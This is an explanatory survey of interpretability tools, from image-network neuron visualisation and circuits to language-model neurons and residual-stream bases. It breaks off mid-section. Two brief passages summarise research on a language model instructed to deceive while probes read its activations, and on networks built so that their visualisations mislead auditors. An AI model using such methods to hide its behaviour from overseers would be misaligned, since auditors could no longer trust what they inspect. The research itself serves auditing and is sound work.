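# How the tools for interpreting neural networks developed, from single neurons to sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

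## What there is to inspect in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A training procedure gradually adjusts those numbers until the network does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Engineers choose the procedure and the training data but not what the network learns, and the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies which parts of a network compute what, and how the parts work together.

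A researcher with a copy of a network can print out every number in it. But the numbers have no labels, and a large language model has billions of them, so researchers must first choose which ones each interpretability tool will read or change.

### Weights, activations and neurons

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes from a particular input. A question about Paris and a page of Python code pass through the same weights but produce different activations. Most interpretability tools work on activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that the field had paid little attention to how the weights produce them.

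The basic unit of computation is the neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function called a nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, and its weights for them are 1.0, −0.5 and 2.0. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 1.0 + 2.0 = 1.5. A common nonlinearity, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 1.5. If the second input rises to 6.0, the sum becomes 0.5 − 3.0 + 2.0 = −0.5, and the activation is zero. In effect, the weights describe a pattern (third input high, second input low), and the activation measures how well the input fits it.

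The nonlinearity makes depth useful. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one weighted sum with different weights, so a network without nonlinearities could do no more with a hundred layers than with one.

### Image classifiers and transformers

The first networks that researchers inspected closely in the deep learning era were convolutional image classifiers. A neuron in such a network applies the same small grid of weights to every patch of the image, producing a map with one activation per patch. If the grid fits a curve at a certain angle, the map has high values wherever that curve appears. Neurons in later layers scan the maps from earlier layers in the same way, and the last layer scores each possible label. The design suits inspection because researchers can look at the patches that excite a neuron. Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer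 & Glossary* that every set of activations in a typical convolutional network comes straight after a ReLU, so all of them are activations of neurons.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is less uniform. Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", the program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. It then looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vector has several hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position then has one running vector, which every layer takes as input and adds something to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers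 pass information through it.

The layers alternate between two kinds. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, then converts the scores into fractions that add up to 1. It mixes the vectors from those positions in these proportions, passes the mixture through a weight matrix and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head draws on is separable from what information it copies from them.

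An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It typically contains four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the whole stream at its position and applies a nonlinearity to produce its activation. The activation scales the neuron's own output vector, and the layer adds all the scaled vectors to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron's input weights as a pattern detector and its output vector as the content the neuron adds when it detects the pattern. The paper reserves the word "neuron" for these units, since the other numbers in a transformer do not come from this kind of nonlinearity.

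Nanda uses the Eiffel Tower sentence to illustrate how the parts might work together. At the position of "Tower", early layers detect that the token ends the name "Eiffel Tower" and add the information that the tower is in Paris. A later head moves that information to the position of "in", where the model uses it to predict the next token. A final weight matrix turns the last position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

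Because the layers only ever add to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

final vector = token's initial vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The last step is linear too, apart from a normalisation that rescales the vector. So a researcher can work out how much each head or neuron contributed directly to the score for "Paris", as Ferrando and colleagues show. This calculation leaves out indirect contributions, where one component changes what a later one does, and these cause much of the difficulty of interpreting transformers. The other difficulty is size. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, a residual stream of 12,288 dimensions and about 4.7 million MLP neurons.

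### Neurons and directions

An activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and its coordinates can be given along different sets of directions. For example, a layer of two neurons might have activations 3 and 4, which are the point's coordinates along the neurons' own axes. The same point can be described using the direction (0.6, 0.8), which lies between those axes, and a second direction at right angles to it. Its coordinate along the first direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and along the second it is 0. Both sets of coordinates hold the same information, but if the network represents "this text is French" along (0.6, 0.8), the new coordinates show one strongly present feature, while the original ones show two partly active neurons whose activity is hard to explain.

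When researchers say that a feature is a direction, they mean that the feature's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. A later layer can compute this strength with a weighted sum, the operation that networks perform most, and an earlier layer can increase it by adding a vector in the same direction. The idea that networks represent features this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network could represent more features than it has neurons if the directions overlap slightly, a possibility called superposition.

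The hypothesis has broad support, but some evidence goes against it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, review a case in which language models do calendar arithmetic by arranging the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which no single direction can capture. They also describe an apparent exception that turned out to be linear. When researchers looked for the positions of black and white pieces in the activations of a model trained on the board game Othello, they could recover the board only with a nonlinear method. Nanda later found that a linear method was enough to identify which pieces belonged to the player to move and which to the opponent. A feature may fail to look like a direction because the researcher has described it in terms that the model does not use.

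Whether the coordinate axes deserve special attention depends on the part of the network. Inside an MLP layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the axes affect the computation, and there is some reason to expect features to line up with them. This is called a privileged basis. In theory, the residual stream doesn't have one. One could rotate the entire stream, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and get exactly the same outputs, so this gives no reason to expect entry number 300 of the vector to mean anything by itself. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* examines evidence that individual coordinates do stand out in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights in training.

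### Observing and intervening

Researchers can observe a network's activations or intervene on them. To observe, they record activations while the network runs as usual. They may collect the texts on which a neuron is most active, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. To intervene, they pause the run partway, change an activation and let the rest of the computation continue from the new value. Ablation sets the activation to zero or another neutral value, such as its average. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from another run. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from "the capital of Italy is", inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is", and checking whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Steering adds a vector to the activation, such as a supposed French direction,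 to see whether the model's output changes as expected.

Observing a neuron's activations can only establish correlation. For example, a neuron that is active on every French text in a collection may help the model continue in French, or it may only respond to accented letters, possibly without any later layer using it. The recorded activations would look the same in each case. Ablating the neuron distinguishes these cases, because the output changes only if something downstream depends on it.

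Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the information a probe can read from a model's activations differs from what drives the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, to deceive while judging factual statements true or false, and used a probe that reads truth from its activations. With a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate parts, they ranked the parts by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 parts appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing parts that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing parts that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random parts flipped 1%. The gap was narrower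 when the team repeated the test over five random samples, at 10.5% against 5.9%. The parts most aligned with the probe had some effect on the answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which parts drove them.

Interventions can also mislead. Setting an activation to zero may put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, and Bereska and Gavves warn that breaking a model's behaviour in this way reveals little about how the behaviour comes about. An ablation may also change nothing because another component can do the same job. Researchers tend to use observation to find candidates and intervention to test them.

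### What to ask of a tool

Interpretability tools can be compared by which unit they describe, whether the description is faithful (meaning that it matches what the model itself computes), how much of the model they cover, and how much labour they take.

Interpreting a neural network starts with choosing which unit to study. Engineers build networks from neurons, attention heads and layers, but training does not guarantee that each of these has a single function. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Researchers can instead study directions in activation space, or circuits, which are connected sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

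Faithfulness is hard to judge by eye because people are good at finding themes. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, in which human annotators described what the texts that most strongly activated a given direction had in common. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which collection the texts came from. A better test is whether a description correctly predicts how the model behaves on new inputs or after an intervention.

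How much of a network a tool needs to cover depends on its purpose. Monitoring one kind of behaviour may require understanding only a few components on a narrow range of inputs, while showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would require a nearly complete inventory of the model. Published successes can give too favourable an impression of coverage, since researchers have tended to pick tasks that are simple to define and study.

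Inspecting a network takes human time and computation. Testing a component by intervention usually requires running the model again, and a model the size of GPT-3 has millions of neurons, each of which can be tested on any number of prompts. Researchers must then interpret the results. They have used language models for part of this work, since these can write descriptions of neurons from examples, but the descriptions also need checking.

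The tools appeared in roughly this order. Work on what activates single neurons in image classifiers grew rapidly from around 2014 and led to the first descriptions of circuits by 2020. Barez and colleagues date the peak of work on probes to between 2016 and 2019. The logit lens, which applies a language model's final output step to its intermediate layers, dates from 2020, and patching studies of attention heads multiplied in 2022 and 2023. Sparse autoencoders followed in 2023 and 2024, and circuit tracing in 2025. Methods for describing activations in plain language developed from 2024 onwards, and in 2026 some researchers returned to studying individual neurons.

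## Single neurons and small circuits in image networks

The first layer of an image network is easy to inspect. Each neuron has one weight for every pixel of the patch it covers, so a researcher can display the weights as a small picture, which often resembles an edge or a pen stroke. Neurons in deeper layers apply their weights to the activations of other neurons, so a picture of those weights means little unless the viewer knows what the earlier neurons respond to. From 2009, researchers studied what the deeper neurons respond to, and by 2020 they had begun to interpret the weights between them.

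### Making an image that excites a neuron

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, searched for the image that excites a given neuron most, a method they called activation maximisation. They wrote the problem as

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where x is the image as a list of pixel values, θ is the network's weights, which stay fixed, and h is the neuron's weighted sum before the nonlinearity. The condition ‖x‖ = ρ fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without it, one could often raise the activation indefinitely just by scaling the image up.

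For a first-layer neuron, the best image is a scaled copy of the neuron's own weights. If the weights are 1, −2 and 2 and ρ is 3, the best input is (1, −2, 2), which gives a weighted sum of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, more than any other input of that size. Deeper neurons have no such simple solution, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They started from random pixels and computed the gradient, which lists how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. They then changed every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the activation, rescaled the image to its fixed size, and repeated these steps until the activation nearly stopped rising. Training a network also uses gradients, but it adjusts the weights and keeps the images fixed.

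The team tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. Gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum, so they ran it from nine random starting points per neuron. To their surprise, most starting points led to roughly the same picture. They also checked that the picture made for one neuron excited mostly that neuron, not its neighbours.

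A simpler method is to run many images through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. These images are now usually called dataset examples. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that the researcher must still decide how many images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each image matters.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used both methods on a much larger network, with a billion connections. They trained it for three days on 1,000 machines to reconstruct frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, about a third of which showed faces. The best neuron classified 81.7% of them correctly, though the network had been trained without labels. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters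 scored 74%. Both the test images that activated this neuron most strongly and the image made by optimisation showed faces. When the team removed frames with detectable faces from the training data, the best neuron's score on faces fell to 72.5%. In the original network, another neuron reached 74.8% on cat faces.

### Why the images needed regularisation

In modern image classifiers, plain gradient ascent mostly produces noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, showed that the images fill with fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the neuron but never occur in photographs. They linked these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They did not claim to understand the effect fully, but part of the cause seems to be that layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones create checkerboard patterns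 in the gradient.

The remedy is regularisation, which adds constraints that push the search towards more natural images. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step, but this also suppresses real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. A third uses a separate model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the separate model. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined small random movements with a change of coordinates that treats coarse and fine patterns more evenly, and ran 2,560 steps per image.

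They applied the method to GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, a classifier trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research's blog post accompanying the article, describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

"Feature Visualization" argued that optimising an image to activate a neuron has an advantage over looking at dataset examples, because it separates what causes the neuron to activate from what merely tends to appear alongside it. However, a single optimised image can suggest too narrow an explanation. The image for one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Adding a term that pushed several optimised images to differ from each other produced some without eyes, and fur texture seemed the better description. The dataset examples supported this description, and included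 a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. For another neuron, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. The paper treated such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

### Network Dissection

Someone still had to look at every picture and decide what it showed. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this step by comparing each neuron with a fixed list of concepts. They combined several image collections into a dataset called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears.

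The method first records a neuron's activation map on every image in the collection. It then sets a threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, enlarges each map to the size of the image, and marks the regions above the threshold. Finally, it compares these regions with the labelled pixels of each concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one region

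Suppose that a neuron's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 1,500, and 400 pixels belong to both. Together, the two regions cover 1,000 + 1,500 − 400 = 2,100 pixels, so the score is 400 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.19. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeded 0.04. Even with an overlap of only 100 pixels, the score would be 100 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.042, and the neuron would count as a lamp detector although 900 of its 1,000 marked pixels lay outside the lamps. The cut-off is this low partly because the activation threshold is high, which leaves a neuron with too few marked pixels to cover much of a large object. The team found that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

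To check the labels, they turned to AlexNet, an earlier classifier with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise types of places. Human raters had already described its neurons from the image patches that excited them most. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, broke the results down by type of concept:

| Layer | Neurons that raters could interpret | Colours and textures | Objects and parts | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
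|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 122 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 144 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 130 | 91% | 71% |

Raters could interpret about three quarters of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, and most of those responded to objects or their parts. The automatic labels were worse than human ones in every layer. The method can only label concepts in its collection, and it keeps only the best label for each neuron even when several pass, so it can miss a second meaning.

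A neuron's match with a label is only a correlation, so Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested what happened when they set neurons to zero in VGG-16, a deeper network that they had trained on 365 types of scene. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the team kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The network depended on a small group of neurons for each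 class, and many of them had a recognisable meaning.

### Rotating the neurons' axes

A layer's activations can be described along many sets of directions, and the directions that correspond to single neurons might be no easier to interpret than any others. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons. Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth layer. They applied a random rotation, which replaced the 256 activations with 256 weighted mixtures of them, and ran Network Dissection on the mixtures. The mixtures detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons.

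The rotation destroys no information. After Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The neurons' axes were therefore easier to interpret than the rotated ones, even though the network could classify images about as well with either. This fits the idea of a privileged basis. It shows that neurons are much better directions to study than random ones, but not that they are the best. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often looked meaningful too, though less often than neurons.

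### Tests of the synthetic images

An image of a neuron's preferred input explains something only if a person can use it to predict what the neuron will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on InceptionV1. They showed participants reference images for a neuron and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images as references and 92% of the time with photographs from the dataset, and they answered faster and more confidently with the photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing neurons that looked especially interpretable made no significant difference. The task was fairly easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the neuron's activation range.

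Optimised images are supposed to isolate what causes a neuron to activate, whereas photographs may help in this task because they share incidental details with the test photographs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimised images help people understand these causes. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different area, and asked participants which version would activate the neuron more. Knowing whether a neuron responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face should help participants choose. Participants scored 60% without references, 67% with optimised images, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference. The optimised images helped a little, but the researchers found no evidence that they conveyed causes better than ordinary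 photographs did.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose optimised images were deliberately misleading. They inserted a small classifier into InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, and used its output to switch a neuron between two paths. The neuron copied one that responds to feathers when the input was a photograph, and one that responds to doughnuts when it was synthetic. Gradient ascent starts from noise, so it always followed the second path and produced a doughnut. With a variant of this circuit, they could make a neuron's optimised image show any picture they liked, including the Mona Lisa. Altering the whole last layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Someone could in principle use the same method to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor.

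Most networks have not been tampered with, so the team also examined the ordinary InceptionV1. They made an optimised image for each class and compared its activations in every layer with those for real photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those for photographs from different classes. They became more alike only in the last third. An optimised image of a cat may therefore drive the "cat" output through different intermediate neurons than a photograph of a cat does.

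Geirhos and colleagues also proved that for any network there is another with the same optimised image but very different behaviour on other inputs, because knowing where a function reaches its maximum reveals little about its values elsewhere. The proof rules out a general guarantee that the images are reliable, but it doesn't imply that they usually mislead, and the human studies found that they carry some information. The researchers recommended using the images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

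A saliency map, another popular kind of picture, marks the pixels of one photograph that mattered for one output, such as the score for "bird". It may suggest that the network relied on the beak, but even a reliable map does not show what any hidden neuron responds to or how neurons combine to produce the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman presented an early version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, which should change any map that explains what the network learned. Simple gradient maps did change, but those from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed the same and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found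 that the outcome depends on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test.

### Zoom In and the first circuits

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying that computation directly, by working out what individual neurons in InceptionV1 respond to and then reading the weights that connect them. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions (often single neurons), and that people can understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

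Their most thorough example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves, each at a different angle. The optimised images showed curves, and so did the photographs that excited these neurons most. The neurons also responded to artificially drawn curves at the expected angles, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, its activation fell and that of the neuron for the next angle rose.

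They then looked at how the network computes this response. A curve neuron takes input from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer. It connects to each one through a five-by-five grid of weights, and each weight multiplies the detector's activation at one position. For an earlier detector with a similar angle, the positive weights formed the shape of the curve itself, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the curve neuron's weighted sum is high when that detector is active all along the arc. Detectors for the opposite angle had negative weights along the same arc, so curves bending the wrong way reduced the sum. Neurons in the next layer combined the curve detectors' outputs to detect circles, spirals and other shapes. Finally, the researchers tested their explanation by using it to set all the weights of a curve circuit by hand, and the result closely mimicked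 the original neurons.

This evidence is much stronger than a picture alone because it includes a mechanism and a reconstruction that could have failed. But the displayed grids combined two successive sets of weights and ignored a nonlinearity between them. Many smaller weights remained unexplained, and the tests could not rule out that something else occasionally activates the neurons.

Circuits deeper in the network worked similarly. One group of neurons detected dogs' heads facing left and another detected heads facing right, and each inhibited the other over several layers. Later neurons combined the two groups and responded to a head facing either way. Another neuron detected cars by combining wheels, windows and car bodies from the previous layer. Its weights favoured windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, where they appear in photographs of cars.

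The researchers expected the layer after the car detector to contain another car neuron, but the detector's output appeared to spread over many neurons that mainly responded to dogs. They took this as an example of superposition, although Cammarata withdrew this reading of the circuit in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

The paper also returned to the neuron that had produced cats, foxes and cars in 2017. This neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its optimised images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the researchers ruled out the possibility that it detected some subtle property shared by cats and cars. They called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle to reading circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that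 a researcher can't examine separately.

The varied inputs that activate a neuron are sometimes related in meaning. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons that respond to the same subject in different forms, such as a photograph of a person and that person's written name. Cammarata recalls that the paper also included an early version of the idea that a neuron's meanings can grow out of one another. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

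### How much of InceptionV1 they could read

By 2021, the Circuits project, which Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Thread: Circuits*, had published an overview of all the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers, grouped by what they respond to. For some of these neurons, such as the curve detectors, the project could also explain how the weights produce the response.

The later layers were much harder to interpret. Cammarata writes that almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to understand at the time. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and a few other simple features in several networks, including AlexNet and VGG-19, but called this evidence for universality anecdotal. They had not compared complete circuits across networks.

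The work was also slow. Olah and colleagues estimated that they had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and said they had only begun to understand a single vision model. The curve detectors alone were the subject of further articles, including *Curve Circuits* by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021). Network Dissection could label neurons without this effort, but only with concepts from its list, and it did not explain how the weights produced the activations. To explain that, a person still had to identify the neurons at both ends of a connection and work out what the weights between them did.

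## Why the image-network tools did not carry over to language models

The first attempts to interpret individual units in language models went well. Most language models then were recurrent networks, which came before the transformer and process text one character or word at a time, carrying a memory from each step to the next. Transformers proved much harder to interpret because of the nature of text, the transformer's design, and the tools that researchers had by 2023.

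### Readable units in recurrent networks

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of either *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel's source code. They focused on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), whose memory is a vector of cells. One cell tracked line length, with a value that started high and fell with each character until the next line break. Other cells were active inside quotation marks, code comments or the brackets after an "if", and another grew more active as the indentation deepened.

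The training procedure could only learn directly from dependencies of up to 100 characters, yet one cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such cells develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones. They presented these cells as examples, which showed that readable cells exist but did not establish that they are common.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a related network with 4,096 units for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte, which is usually one character in English text. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to its activations on labelled reviews and noticed that a single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. On IMDB film reviews, a cut-off on this unit's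 activation classified 92.30% correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, and the best published method at the time reached 94.09%.

They also fixed the unit's value while the model wrote reviews. The reviews came out positive when the value was 1 and negative when it was −1, though some of the negative ones contained a positive sentence. The unit therefore influenced what the model wrote and did not merely correlate with it.

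Radford and colleagues did not know why the model stored sentiment so neatly, but they suggested that the design of LSTMs may play a part. An LSTM updates each memory cell separately:

new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × proposed value

Each cell has its own gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. A network that spread sentiment over twenty cells would have to keep twenty forget gates open together, so using one cell may be easier. The memory of an LSTM therefore has a privileged basis, for much the same reason that a layer of neurons with a nonlinearity does.

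### Searching for the text that excites a neuron

Gradient ascent, the method behind the optimised images, needs an input that can change in small steps. A pixel's brightness can change this way, but a word such as "cat" can only be swapped for a different word. Trying every possible text is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens.

One way round this is to optimise the vectors that represent the tokens, since these can change gradually. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) took this approach with BERT. However, an optimised vector usually lies between the vectors of real words, and the nearest real word may not activate the neuron strongly.

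Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, kept the search closer to real words. They used the Gumbel-softmax trick, which treats each position in the text as a weighted mixture of words during the search and pushes the mixture towards a single word. The resulting texts activated the target neurons more strongly than the best texts from a large collection did. The method is therefore still possible with discrete text, though harder. But a string of words that strongly activates a neuron is not necessarily informative to a reader, as was also true of the noisy images that plain gradient ascent produced for image classifiers.

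### Reading examples, and the effect of attention

Researchers mostly fell back on dataset examples, the real inputs that activate a neuron most. With an image network, a person can see at a glance that nine photographs all contain curves. Text takes longer to read, and it is harder to tell whether ten sentences activate a neuron because of their topic, their grammatical form, a rare word or just their length. Some neurons are still easy to interpret. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one that responds to French text, but also one that responds to six unrelated short phrases.

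Attention makes the examples harder to interpret. A neuron in an image classifier responds to a fixed patch of the image, so whatever activates it must be somewhere in that patch. A transformer's MLP neuron works on one token position, but attention heads may already have copied information there from anywhere earlier in the text. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", a neuron active at "in" may be responding to the preposition or to information about Paris that a head has copied there, and the highlighted token is the same in both cases.

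The neuron's effect is equally hard to see, because later attention heads can carry its output to other positions. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons delete information. These neurons' output vectors point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract from the stream roughly what they detect. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate such a neuron could easily assume that it adds the information it removes.

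Reading the weights between neurons, which had explained the curve detectors in InceptionV1, is also less practical in language models, because the shared residual stream connects each neuron to those in every later layer. Researchers can still calculate the direct connection between two neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight, by multiplying the first neuron's output vector, entry by entry, with the second's input weights and adding up the results. But GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, so it has about 46 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, before counting paths through attention heads. In their 2021 work, Elhage and colleagues mainly studied small transformers without MLP layers, partly because they had much less success in understanding those layers.

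### Rotating the residual stream

Neurons are not the only numbers in a transformer that a researcher might try to read. The residual stream has its own coordinates, but in theory it has no privileged basis, and an example with two coordinates shows why. Suppose a researcher rotates the stream by replacing every vector (x, y) with

(0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y)

and applies the same rotation to the input weights and the output vector of a neuron:

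| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector in the stream | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Neuron's input weights | (1, 3) | (−1.8, 2.6) |
| Weighted sum | 2 + 3 = 5 | −0.72 + 5.72 = 5 |
| Neuron's output vector | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Stream after the neuron has added 5 × its output vector | (7, 1) | (3.4, 6.2) |

The neuron's activation is 5 in both models. The final vector on the right is a rotated version of the one on the left, so the next layer, whose weights are rotated in the same way, also computes the same result in both models. Rotating the vector and the weights together leaves every such weighted sum unchanged, whether there are two dimensions or 12,288. The two models therefore give the same answer to every prompt, although their coordinates hold different numbers. If the first coordinate meant "French" in one model, it would be a mixture of things in the other.

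The argument does not apply inside an MLP layer. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 5 and −5. Applying the ReLU first gives (5, 0), which the rotation turns into (3, 4). Rotating first gives (7, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so rotating the neurons' axes would change the model.

Anthropic researchers tested the argument on a transformer with 200 million parameters. They replaced its normalisation step with a version that treats all directions alike, then applied random rotations to every matrix connected to the residual stream. The model's average prediction error stayed at about 3.02, varying much less than it does between models trained from different random starting points.

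In a typical layer of the original model, however, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. Anthropic's experiments made rounding errors and the normalisation step unlikely causes, which left Adam, the training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the axes along which the program stores the weights. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supported this explanation by finding that models trained with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, did not develop special coordinates. The extreme values therefore seem to be a side effect of training and do not show that these coordinates represent anything a person could name.

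### An illusion of meaning in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used human annotators to show how strongly an apparent meaning can depend on the choice of texts. They drew 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages selected for a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. Each sentence given to BERT starts with a marker, and the team used the final layer's 768-coordinate vector at that marker to represent the whole sentence. They called the coordinates neurons, but they are part of the residual stream rather than units of an MLP layer.

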